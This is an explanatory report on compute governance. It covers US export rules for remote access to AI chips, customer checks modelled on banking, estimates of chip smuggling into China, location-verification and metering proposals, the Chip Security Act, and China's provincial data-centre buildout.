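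Chip-hours can at least put an upper limit on the size of a training run. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours. At their full rated speed, the chips would perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the customer cannot have used more than that to train a model on them. But the operator cannot tell from the bill whether the model reads medical scans or writes malicious software.

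To tell these apart, an operator might have to inspect its customers' code and data. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, notes that providers use encryption and promise confidentiality in their policies, but that governments could require them to disclose more than usage records. Hospitals and banks would have good reason to object. So would AI developers, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft build their own AI models and would be inspecting competitors' work.

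### Two earlier proposals

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, much as banks identify theirs. The companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

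The proposal rested on Biden's 2023 order and on a January 2021 order by President Trump about foreign hackers' use of American servers. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, removing the basis for the training reports. Commerce could still have required the identity checks under the 2021 order, but it does not appear to have done so.

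Congress considered a different approach in the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' access to restricted technology through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, but it had not become law by November. If it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

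### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its own rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority to act without consulting the public first. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027 but must comply in the meantime.

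The main control works as follows:

1. Before shipping AI chips or servers to a data centre outside the United States, the seller asks how the operator checks its customers and who owns them.
2. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. Being aware of a high probability counts as knowledge.
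3. If the seller ships without a licence, it must tell the buyer in writing that a later change to this restricted use needs BIS's permission.
4. If the operator later starts renting that much compute to such companies, it needs a licence itself, even if it had no part in the original sale.

A rule that applies only to sellers who know of a restricted use gives them a reason not to ask about it. BIS dealt with this by presuming that a seller knows if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Operators have a reason to answer, because otherwise sellers may refuse to supply them. But the seller mostly sees the operator's account of its own checks, so a complete but false answer could satisfy both companies.

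The ownership checks go further than the headquarters test, because the operator's records must show whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary. Holland & Knight reads the requirement as widening "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership.

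According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also applies if an operator's customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. An operator can learn that a Singapore developer is renting 1,000 H100s, but it may have no way of knowing who later buys the developer's model.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, as the National Law Review points out, because a chip installed there has not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent the same 1,000 chips in Virginia without triggering the rule. American authorities can investigate a domestic operator more easily than a foreign one, but the 2024 proposal that would have required domestic operators to identify their foreign customers was abandoned.

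### One customer at two sites

Operators cannot avoid the 12 million limit by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. The rule adds up compute across "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system, and a digital connection is enough to link them.

Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Malaysia and 200 B200s in Indonesia from one operator. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and the B200 about 36,000:

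Malaysia: 400 × 15,800 = 6,320,000

Indonesia: 200 × 36,000 = 7,200,000

Total: 13,520,000

Each site is below the limit, but if they are linked, the total is above it and the arrangement needs a licence. The customer could get below the limit by giving up 43 of the B200s, which would bring the total to 11,972,000. The operator could also run the sites as separate systems.

The customer might still need a licence under the 2023 rule. BIS now says that this rule has always applied when a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's compute. If the Malaysian site has only 700 H100s, a customer with 400 uses 57 per cent of them. In BIS's view, chips shipped for this purpose therefore need a licence, however small the site is.

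Law firms differ in how they describe the way compute is added up. Katten advise operators to track the compute they allocate to each group of related customers. WilmerHale describe adding together the compute of all restricted companies at the linked sites. If WilmerHale are right, two unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 400 H100s at the same site would have a combined 12.64 million TPP, which exceeds the limit. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies comment on both the threshold and how the total is calculated.

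If the two sites belong to different companies, each operator may be unaware of the other's contract. A customer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten operators, for a total of 7,000, while each unlinked site stayed just below the limit. Training one large model this way would be inefficient because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model would work much better, since each site can answer different users. BIS says it wants to restrict both training and running models, but the limit is much easier to avoid when running them.

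TPP also does not measure how long chips are used. A customer can rent 750 H100s, which is just below the limit, and keep them for years. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would perform about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year, nine times the size at which the MIRI draft treaty would ban a training run. WilmerHale nevertheless call the limit notably low, because the Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer receive more than twice as much hardware each year without a licence.

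### Recommendations and the 90-day deadline

BIS exempted compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products and content for online shops and social media. It considers these systems less dangerous than other AI. Systems that generate new text, images or software don't qualify. The supplier must report the customer, the amount of compute and the checks it carried out.

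This exemption depends on what the chips are doing, which is what an operator is least able to see. A social media company could use its rented chips to rank videos during the day and train a chatbot at night. The operator might notice a change in network traffic, but an inspector would probably need access to the customer's software to prove a breach. Katten also found a contradiction in the rule. The rule's introduction says that operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days, but the exemption says they do not need one.

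Operators that were already renting more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough, so a backlog at BIS could make even a careful operator miss the deadline. The Legal 500 notes that the rule does not specify what will happen to operators that apply in time but do not receive a licence. BIS has also not said what would persuade it to approve an application.

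The stated penalty for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that plans to buy new chips every year or two, but a much weaker one to an operator that already has enough chips and expects to earn more from its Chinese customers than it would lose by falling behind.

### Five countries, and Malaysia's own rules

The new country licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of what the chips will be used for. BIS thinks chips sent to these countries are more likely than usual to be diverted. It will review each application individually, considering how effective the country's export controls are and how well its officials cooperate with BIS. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

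The exemption for recipients with American headquarters or parents applies only to this country licence, not to the data-centre control. An American operator in Malaysia can therefore import H100s without a licence, but needs one to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company. The exporter's monthly reports must also name the parties' ultimate parents and any additional users (National Law Review, 2026).

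The Bureau of Industry and Security is also trying to make foreign governments act as gatekeepers. It warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that those that do could face import restrictions, stricter export licensing or a lower status in the American control system.

In July 2025 Malaysia started requiring a permit and 30 days' notice to export or trans-ship high-performance American AI chips. In November 2026, shortly before BIS released its rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard (2026).

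Comparing a data centre's chip imports with its power use can reveal missing or idle chips. If a data centre reports importing 8,000 H100s, they should fill about 1,000 servers, which would draw about 10 megawatts at full load. If the site uses only 4 megawatts, many of the chips are idle, have not been installed or are somewhere else. Malaysian officials can compare customs records with electricity bills much more easily than BIS can from Washington. But a full and busy data centre would pass this test no matter who was renting it, so disclosing imports and power use would help more against smuggling than against forbidden rentals.

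### Doubts about the law

Export control law deals with goods, software and technology that move to another country or another person. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of its existing ones, but Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) points out that, besides controlling shipments, the rule restricts how companies use chips that are already abroad.

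BIS tries to close this gap by treating a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer within the country, even though the chip's location and owner stay the same. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule, given BIS's earlier advice on computing services and its support for the Remote Access Security Act.

The duties on sellers are probably easier to defend than those on an operator that bought its chips years ago, because sellers' duties concern actual shipments and BIS has long required licences for particular uses. If a court rejected only the operator's duties, BIS could still stop new chips from going to the operator, but it would have little control over the ones already there.

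If the 2023 rule always covered chips for data centres used mainly by Chinese companies, some suppliers and operators may have been breaking the law for three years, and BIS encourages them to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past data centres contestable, so a company that reports itself could be admitting to something that a court might later decide was legal. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS had told "bona fide" operators that they could continue to use their chips until further notice, although Holland & Knight (2026) observed that it did not define "bona fide".

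Much of the early public response came from law firms that advise the affected industries, and these firms have an interest in making compliance sound demanding. One of them, Katten, advises operators to ban restricted use and resale in their contracts and to reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off. It also advises lenders to check export compliance before financing a data centre. If lenders do so, an operator could lose funding for weak customer checks before BIS has investigated it.

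### What happened in banking

Checks on cloud customers are modelled on those that banks carry out. American banks must verify who their customers are, keep records, and report suspicious activity and cash transactions above $10,000. Most other countries have similar rules.

Bank checks against money laundering have had discouraging results. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized or froze well under 1 per cent of such money, probably around 0.2 per cent. These figures are rough because nobody can observe the total directly, and they omit crimes that the checks deterred and arrests that recovered no money. Still, they make it unlikely that bank checks catch most offenders.

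In a field experiment on identity checks, described in *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) posed as customers and sent more than 7,000 e-mails to about 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it asked for no identity documents at all. Most of these firms were not banks, but they sell the kind of shell company that a customer barred from renting chips could use to rent them.

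The checks are also expensive. In 2017, 19 large American banks spent about $2.4 billion on these duties, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, according to a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents such banks. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up about 4 per cent of the reports. If that share applied to all 640,000, about one alert in 625 led to a follow-up. The institute has a reason to emphasise waste because it wants lighter rules, and the follow-up figure may miss cases where investigators used a report without telling the bank. A 2020 Government Accountability Office study of 11 banks found that compliance cost the three smallest about 2 per cent of their operating expenses, and the three largest less than 1 per cent. Small cloud operators might have a similar disadvantage.

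Banks have sometimes neglected to monitor transactions for money laundering. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said it had left 92 per cent of its transaction volume unmonitored for about six years, during which three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

Cloud operators should find it easier than banks to know their largest customers. A bank may have millions of customers, while few companies rent 760 H100s at a time. At $2 per chip per hour, that rental would cost about $13 million a year, so an operator could afford to visit the customer's offices and trace its owners. The 0.2 per cent seizure rate is therefore a poor guide to the share of forbidden rentals that operators would detect.

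Banks have an easier task in other respects. They send their reports to a national agency, which can compare information from many banks, and splitting cash deposits to stay below $10,000 is a crime. The November rule creates no similar central record of rentals, and it appears to let a customer divide its work among unlinked data centres. Authorities can also freeze stolen money after they find it, but closing a customer's account does not take away a model the customer has already trained and whose weights it has copied.

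Banks that fear large penalties sometimes close the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as charities working in war zones, because investigating each customer costs more than the account earns. Cloud operators could respond to the November rule in the same way. Their commercial interests would normally lead them to accept too many customers, but the presumption of knowledge and the threat of losing future chips could make them refuse too many. Because operators do not need a licence to refuse a customer, BIS would hear little about the honest companies they turned away.

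## Checking where chips are

A cloud operator can check its customers only if the chips are still in its data centre. After a sale, BIS mostly relies on the buyer to say where the chips are. Nobody knows how many have been diverted, so researchers estimate the number from court cases, news reports and Chinese sellers' prices and inventories.

### How many chips are missing

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents of AI chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the compute of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's. The table compares this estimate with two earlier ones.

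| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | 2024–2025, partly projected | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI, a research organisation, made two estimates and combined them. For the first, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips and got about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Allegations about two companies account for nine-tenths of the total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and Megaspeed imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia later found at its sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never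 have reached China.

The researchers reduced the total to allow for this, then raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed. Their central guess was that journalists and officials detect a quarter of all chip smuggling, but they considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents did reach China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at 10 per cent. The guess draws partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to how much chip smuggling is detected.

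For its second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. It assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. This gave a central figure of 700,000, against 530,000 from the first method. The agreement offers only limited reassurance, because both methods rely on wide guesses and some of the same news reports. Epoch also took much of the second method from CNAS, a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk built directly on CNAS's figure. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

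Customs records provide more independent evidence. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024–2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap, though customs offices also sometimes classify the same goods differently. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 diverted shipments worth only about $13.4 million. That total includes only shipments its investigators could document, so it does not contradict the larger estimates.

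Prosecutors have won some cases, and officers have stopped some shipments. In a Florida case described by Fortune (2026), prosecutors said 400 A100 chips had reached China, but that officers had stopped ten supercomputers with H100s and a separate batch of 50 H200s. In March 2026, prosecutors announced the arrest of a Supermicro co-founder.

In the mid-2020s, BIS had only about a dozen export control officers overseas to look for missing chips, and one covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress has considered paying insiders for information instead. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. A warehouse worker whose report led to a $50 million fine could receive at least $5 million.

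### Four kinds of check

Ansari sorted proposed checks by how close they were to use in April 2026. "Near-term" means engineers could build a tool without new fundamental research.

| Tool | Readiness | In use by late 2026 | Still only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and owners | Near-term | Companies' own sales and site records | A shared national or international registry |
| Physical inspection | Deployable now | Visits by Nvidia and BIS | Routine surprise visits to random samples |
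| Timed location check | Near-term in software | Demonstrations on H100s; Nvidia's own tracking software | A legal requirement for exported chips |
| Metering or limiting use | Needs research | Counters that engineers use to find faults | Meters and licences that owners cannot bypass |

### Registries and random samples

A registry of serial numbers, owners and approved locations is easiest to start at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world made chips with reasonably advanced processes (below 14 nanometres), and Nvidia already gives its recent chips secret keys that can prove each chip's identity.

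Nvidia could run a registry of its chips cheaply, but it may not hear about later resales, and a full registry would expose sales that had gone wrong. The US Bureau of Industry and Security could combine Nvidia's and AMD's records and compare them with customs data, but foreign governments would then be giving the United States a list of their data centres. They might prefer an international body, although its list would also be valuable to spies. Sastry and colleagues warn that an oppressive government could misuse a registry to find and control people who own chips.

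A registry also lets inspectors check a large site without counting everything. If they choose *n* chips at random, then

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − share missing)<sup>n</sup>

If 500 chips are missing from a site that should have 10,000, inspectors who pick 60 chips at random from the site's records have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing. If only 50 are missing, they need to pick about 600 for the same chance. Inspections therefore detect large diversions more reliably than small ones.

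The sample must come from the registry, and the operator must not know it in advance. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the bill before Congress mentions only "periodic" audits, which would leave an operator time to prepare. Rehman has no legal training and was reading the March 2026 version, but the concern about advance notice applies whatever the final wording. The Commerce Department could still require surprise visits when it writes the detailed rules.

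Nvidia sends its own staff to check some large orders. One $120 million order was big enough to trigger such a visit, but Epoch still lists its 2,400 chips as allegedly smuggled. Nvidia's inspectors know the hardware, but Nvidia profits from the sale. Inspectors from BIS have no such interest but need the host government's cooperation, and inspectors from an international body might get in more easily.

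Inspectors need to read only the chips' serial numbers, so they can do their job without seeing customers' data, whoever employs them. But visits take a lot of labour and don't show where the chips were in the months between inspections.

### Timing a signal

A location check can run every day without a visit. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method, which relies on "landmark servers" in known places:

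1. A landmark server sends the chip a message.
2. The chip replies with a cryptographic signature that proves its identity.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip over optical fibre after 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would allow 900 kilometres, which still rules out China.

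A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less than a fast one. Cables take detours and busy networks add delays, so the reply from a chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 30 milliseconds. That would show only that the chip is within 3,000 kilometres of the server, an area that includes southern China. The inspector would have to try again, use a closer server or send someone to look. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that a cheat can add delay to a signal but not remove it, so tampering only makes the possible area larger.

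The method seems cheap. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a few dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. In their IAPS study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, they considered timing the most promising approach. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 servers could locate chips accurately worldwide, and that Nvidia would only need to update the chips' built-in software.

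Timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in or who is renting it.

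The check relies on a secret key inside the chip, so someone who extracted the key could imitate the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising chips by small physical differences instead. They identified up to 100 per cent of chips correctly, but only in small tests.

### Nvidia's tracking software

In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a program to help customers monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the program. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software is free and covers more than 100,000 chips. If Epoch is right about the world's total compute, those chips probably account for about 1 per cent of it or less.

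The operator installs the program on its servers, and the program sends data about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the program works with three generations of chips but can cryptographically confirm the identity of only the newer two. The H100 and H200 belong to the oldest generation. Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during BIS audits, when the requirement starts or what happens to operators that refuse.

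This arrangement gives Nvidia information about how its customers use their machines, which some may not want a supplier to have. A timed check could reveal less, since the server needs only a signed reply and the time it took to arrive. If BIS ran the landmark servers, it would not have to trust Nvidia, but operators abroad would have to let an American agency contact their machines. An international chip agency, if one existed, could run the servers and publish the software for every government to inspect.

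Operators mainly care about getting their chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new American rules were another hurdle for honest customers. He would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval.

### Chips that count or stop

More ambitious designs would make the chip itself limit what its owner can do. The H100 already counts its operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's software. Governance would require counters that the owner cannot alter.

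Ansari describes a design in which a chip receives a signed licence for a set number of operations and stops working properly once it has used them up. An H100 licensed for 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP would reach that limit in about 12 days at full rated speed. A thousand such chips could together complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the licence issuer would also need to know which chips were working together.

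The design spreads up to 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so they would take up little space:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 per cent

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once engineers add protection against physical attacks. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case and has it check everything that goes in or out of the AI chip. This design is easier to protect but might slow the chip down. Nobody has built a working prototype of either design.

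Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would become widespread four years after that. If they had started in 2026, it would be common in about 2032 at the earliest. By then, in Ansari's pessimistic scenario, chip production may have spread to so many countries that the United States and its allies could no longer require it. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips but not on thousands. Ansari therefore thinks the chips should show evidence of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, but need not be impossible to break.

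If the operator runs the meter, it does little more than improve billing. If a national agency issues the licences, it can switch off computers in other countries, including those in hospitals. If several governments all had to sign each renewal, any one of them could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If only a majority had to sign, that majority could shut down the minority's chips.

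### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require much less. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a timed check, an inspection or a statement from the company. The department could waive some requirements if they would harm American competitiveness.

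The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet published or passed the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it. Nvidia now requires some of its own customers to use tracking, so it can hardly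 argue that tracking is impossible.

According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Nvidia also described the known diversion as "insignificant" compared with China's existing computing capacity. Epoch's central estimate contradicts this, and even its lowest plausible figure, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is not trivial. Nvidia is right that courts have confirmed far less diversion.

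Its security objection is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the text rules out any requirement for a kill switch. That addresses the fear of a remote shutdown but addresses the fear of spying less fully, because any program that reports to an outside server gives hackers another target. Data centres with no internet connection could use inspections instead.

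China raised similar fears before Nvidia required tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A Chinese buyer still has to trust software written by an American company that must obey American law. A promise in an American statute may not reassure the buyer, because Congress can change the statute.

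Foster has said he will propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before going online. Supporters of the current act can truthfully tell foreign buyers that it does not let Washington switch off their chips, but that would not be true of Foster's next bill.

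## China's central plans and provincial data centres

China's central government decides which foreign chips may enter the country and says where it would like data centres to be built, but it cannot make American companies sell it their best chips. It left most of the building to provinces, cities and companies. Since 2025 it has taken back some control over construction, because local governments had built many data centres with too few customers.

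### Who decides what

In December 2021, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central government's planning agency, named four computing hubs in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. Data Center Dynamics' *China plans four more data center mega clusters* reports that the NDRC then added four more, around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta, Guangdong and Hong Kong, and the cities of Chengdu and Chongqing. The programme, called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", was launched in February 2022. It aims to send data from the crowded east to western regions with more energy and fewer people, as Huld explains in *Eastern Data, Western Computing*. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the central government now also wants western data centres to use up surplus wind and solar power.

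| | What it decides or provides |
|---|---|
| Central government | Hub locations, targets, technical standards, reviews of new projects, permission to buy foreign chips |
| Provinces and cities | Land, electricity, subsidies and vouchers; many also own data-centre companies |
| State telecom companies | Networks and many large data centres |
| Private companies | Their own data centres and clouds |

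At first the central government seemed to guide companies and regional authorities rather than invest directly, according to *Compute at Scale* (2023), a study of the data-centre industry. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, says the government had invested 44 billion yuan (about $6 billion) by August 2024, out of more than 200 billion in total. Even the total was far below the 400 billion yuan a year that an official at an NDRC-affiliated centre, quoted in China Daily's *Western regions to gain computing power*, expected in 2022.

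Companies could still build outside the hubs, but Sixth Tone reported that they would get no local government incentives there.

Cities also subsidise users through compute vouchers. A company rents computing time from an approved data centre, and the city pays part of the bill. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that at least 17 cities had promised vouchers, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000. At $2 per chip per hour, the larger sum would rent 100 H100s for about two months. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, those chips would perform about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, one five-hundredth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 American executive order. Vouchers can direct money to the data centres that users want, but only if users may spend them outside the city that issued them.

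### Building ahead of demand

Zhongwei, a city in Ningxia, moved farmers to make room for a data-centre park. Planners wanted to raise Ningxia's capacity from 30,000 server racks in 2020 to 720,000 in 2025, according to *Oceans of data lift all boats*, a paper by MERICS, a German think tank on China. Zhongwei's data centres were two-thirds idle in 2021, before the national programme started.

State investment in computing centres rose tenfold, from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, according to procurement documents cited in a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025). By June 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) had licensed at least 7,000 centres. Cancellations also rose, from 11 in 2023 to more than 100 in the 18 months before the report, about a sixfold increase in the monthly rate. More projects had started, so the share cancelled may have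 grown more slowly.

Estimates of how much capacity is in use range from under 5 per cent to over 70 per cent. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) reports the lowest, from a research centre affiliated with the NDRC. TechRadar's *China is spending billions on eight national datacenter hubs* (2024) reports a figure in between, from the National Data Administration, a government agency. The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026) reports the highest, from Study Times, a newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School.

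| Date | What the figure describes | In use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Data centres in Zhongwei | About 33% | MERICS |
| August 2024 | National hubs | 63% | TechRadar |
| October 2024 | Ordinary processors in privately held servers | Under 5% | The Star |
| July 2025 | Local-government-backed data centres, estimated by four unnamed sources | 20–30% | Malay Mail |
| End of June 2026 | Racks nationwide | 71.4% | The Korea Times |

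These figures measure different things. A customer may rent a rack and leave its chips waiting for work most of the day. If customers occupy 71.4 per cent of racks and the chips in them work 30 per cent of the time, the share of capacity doing useful work is

0.714 × 0.30 ≈ 21 per cent

So the official figure and the Reuters estimate could both be roughly right. Neither shows how much of the idle capacity would be useful for AI. Chinese statistics count a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts, so a server with eight H100s needs as much power as four such racks. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by The Korea Times, says many older data centres are physically unsuitable for AI servers and expensive to convert. China can therefore have empty racks and a shortage of AI computing power at the same time.

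Some newer centres have the wrong chips. Study Times complained that companies backed by local governments had bought mid- and low-end chips that could not keep up with newer AI models. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments had built centres without considering demand because they expected state bodies to be their customers.

Despite the waste, total capacity has grown quickly. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives an official figure of 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. By the end of September 2026 the total was 2.59 million, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). One petaflop is a million billion operations per second, slightly more than an H100 performs on 16-bit numbers. If the 2025 figure is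 also for 16-bit numbers, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, a little below the roughly two million implied by Epoch AI's estimates, which include smuggled chips.

### Beijing takes back some decisions

In early 2025 the NDRC began a nationwide review of data centres. It tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. A source told Reuters that new projects would also need a signed agreement to buy their computing power and have to meet a minimum rate of use. BIS asked chip exporters for purchase orders for a similar reason, to screen out speculative requests. A purchase agreement is weak evidence of demand where a city owns both the data centre and the company that promises to use it.

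That July, President Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Al Jazeera's *الصين تحذر من فوضى الاستثمارات في الذكاء الاصطناعي والمركبات الكهربائية*, which relays a Financial Times report, says he wanted officials to consider the debts they left behind as well as economic growth and the number of large projects. He again warned against blind competition when he visited Ulanqab, a computing centre in Inner Mongolia, in October 2026.

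The central government may have to pay for local mistakes. Hidden local government debt fell from 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 6.5 trillion two years later, according to official figures. But Beijing has been replacing hidden debts with official local government bonds, so local governments still owe much of the difference.

A second policy covers existing data centres. In May 2025 MIIT published a plan to connect public computing power across the country, with common standards by 2026 (CGTN, *China unveils plan for unified computing power network*, 2025). The ministry was also working with the three state telecom companies on a cloud service to sell spare capacity. Chen Yili, an engineer at a think tank affiliated to the ministry, said a single cloud would organise and schedule everything. His slides listed 2028 as the target date for connecting public computing power nationwide.

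By August 2025 ten provinces and cities had linked their own platforms to a national one. *China builds platform to hone AI edge* (People's Daily, 2025) describes a Beijing healthcare company that completed an AI task on machines in Ningxia for 10,000 yuan, when buying and maintaining servers would have cost over 2 million. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the company could have used its own servers for years. It would have been better to compare the cost with that of renting similar machines near Beijing.

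In 2026 the network was still small. According to the official figures in Global Times, a national platform monitored 1,129 facilities and could send work to 110,000 petaflops of computing power:

110,000 ÷ 1,590,000 ≈ 7 per cent of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025

In July the national supercomputing internet, a separate project, opened a central site in Zhengzhou that offers more than 100,000 AI chips, according to Global Times' *China’s national supercomputing internet ‘core node’ goes online* (2026). China therefore appears to have several national platforms for much the same purpose, so a company looking for spare capacity may have to try more than one.

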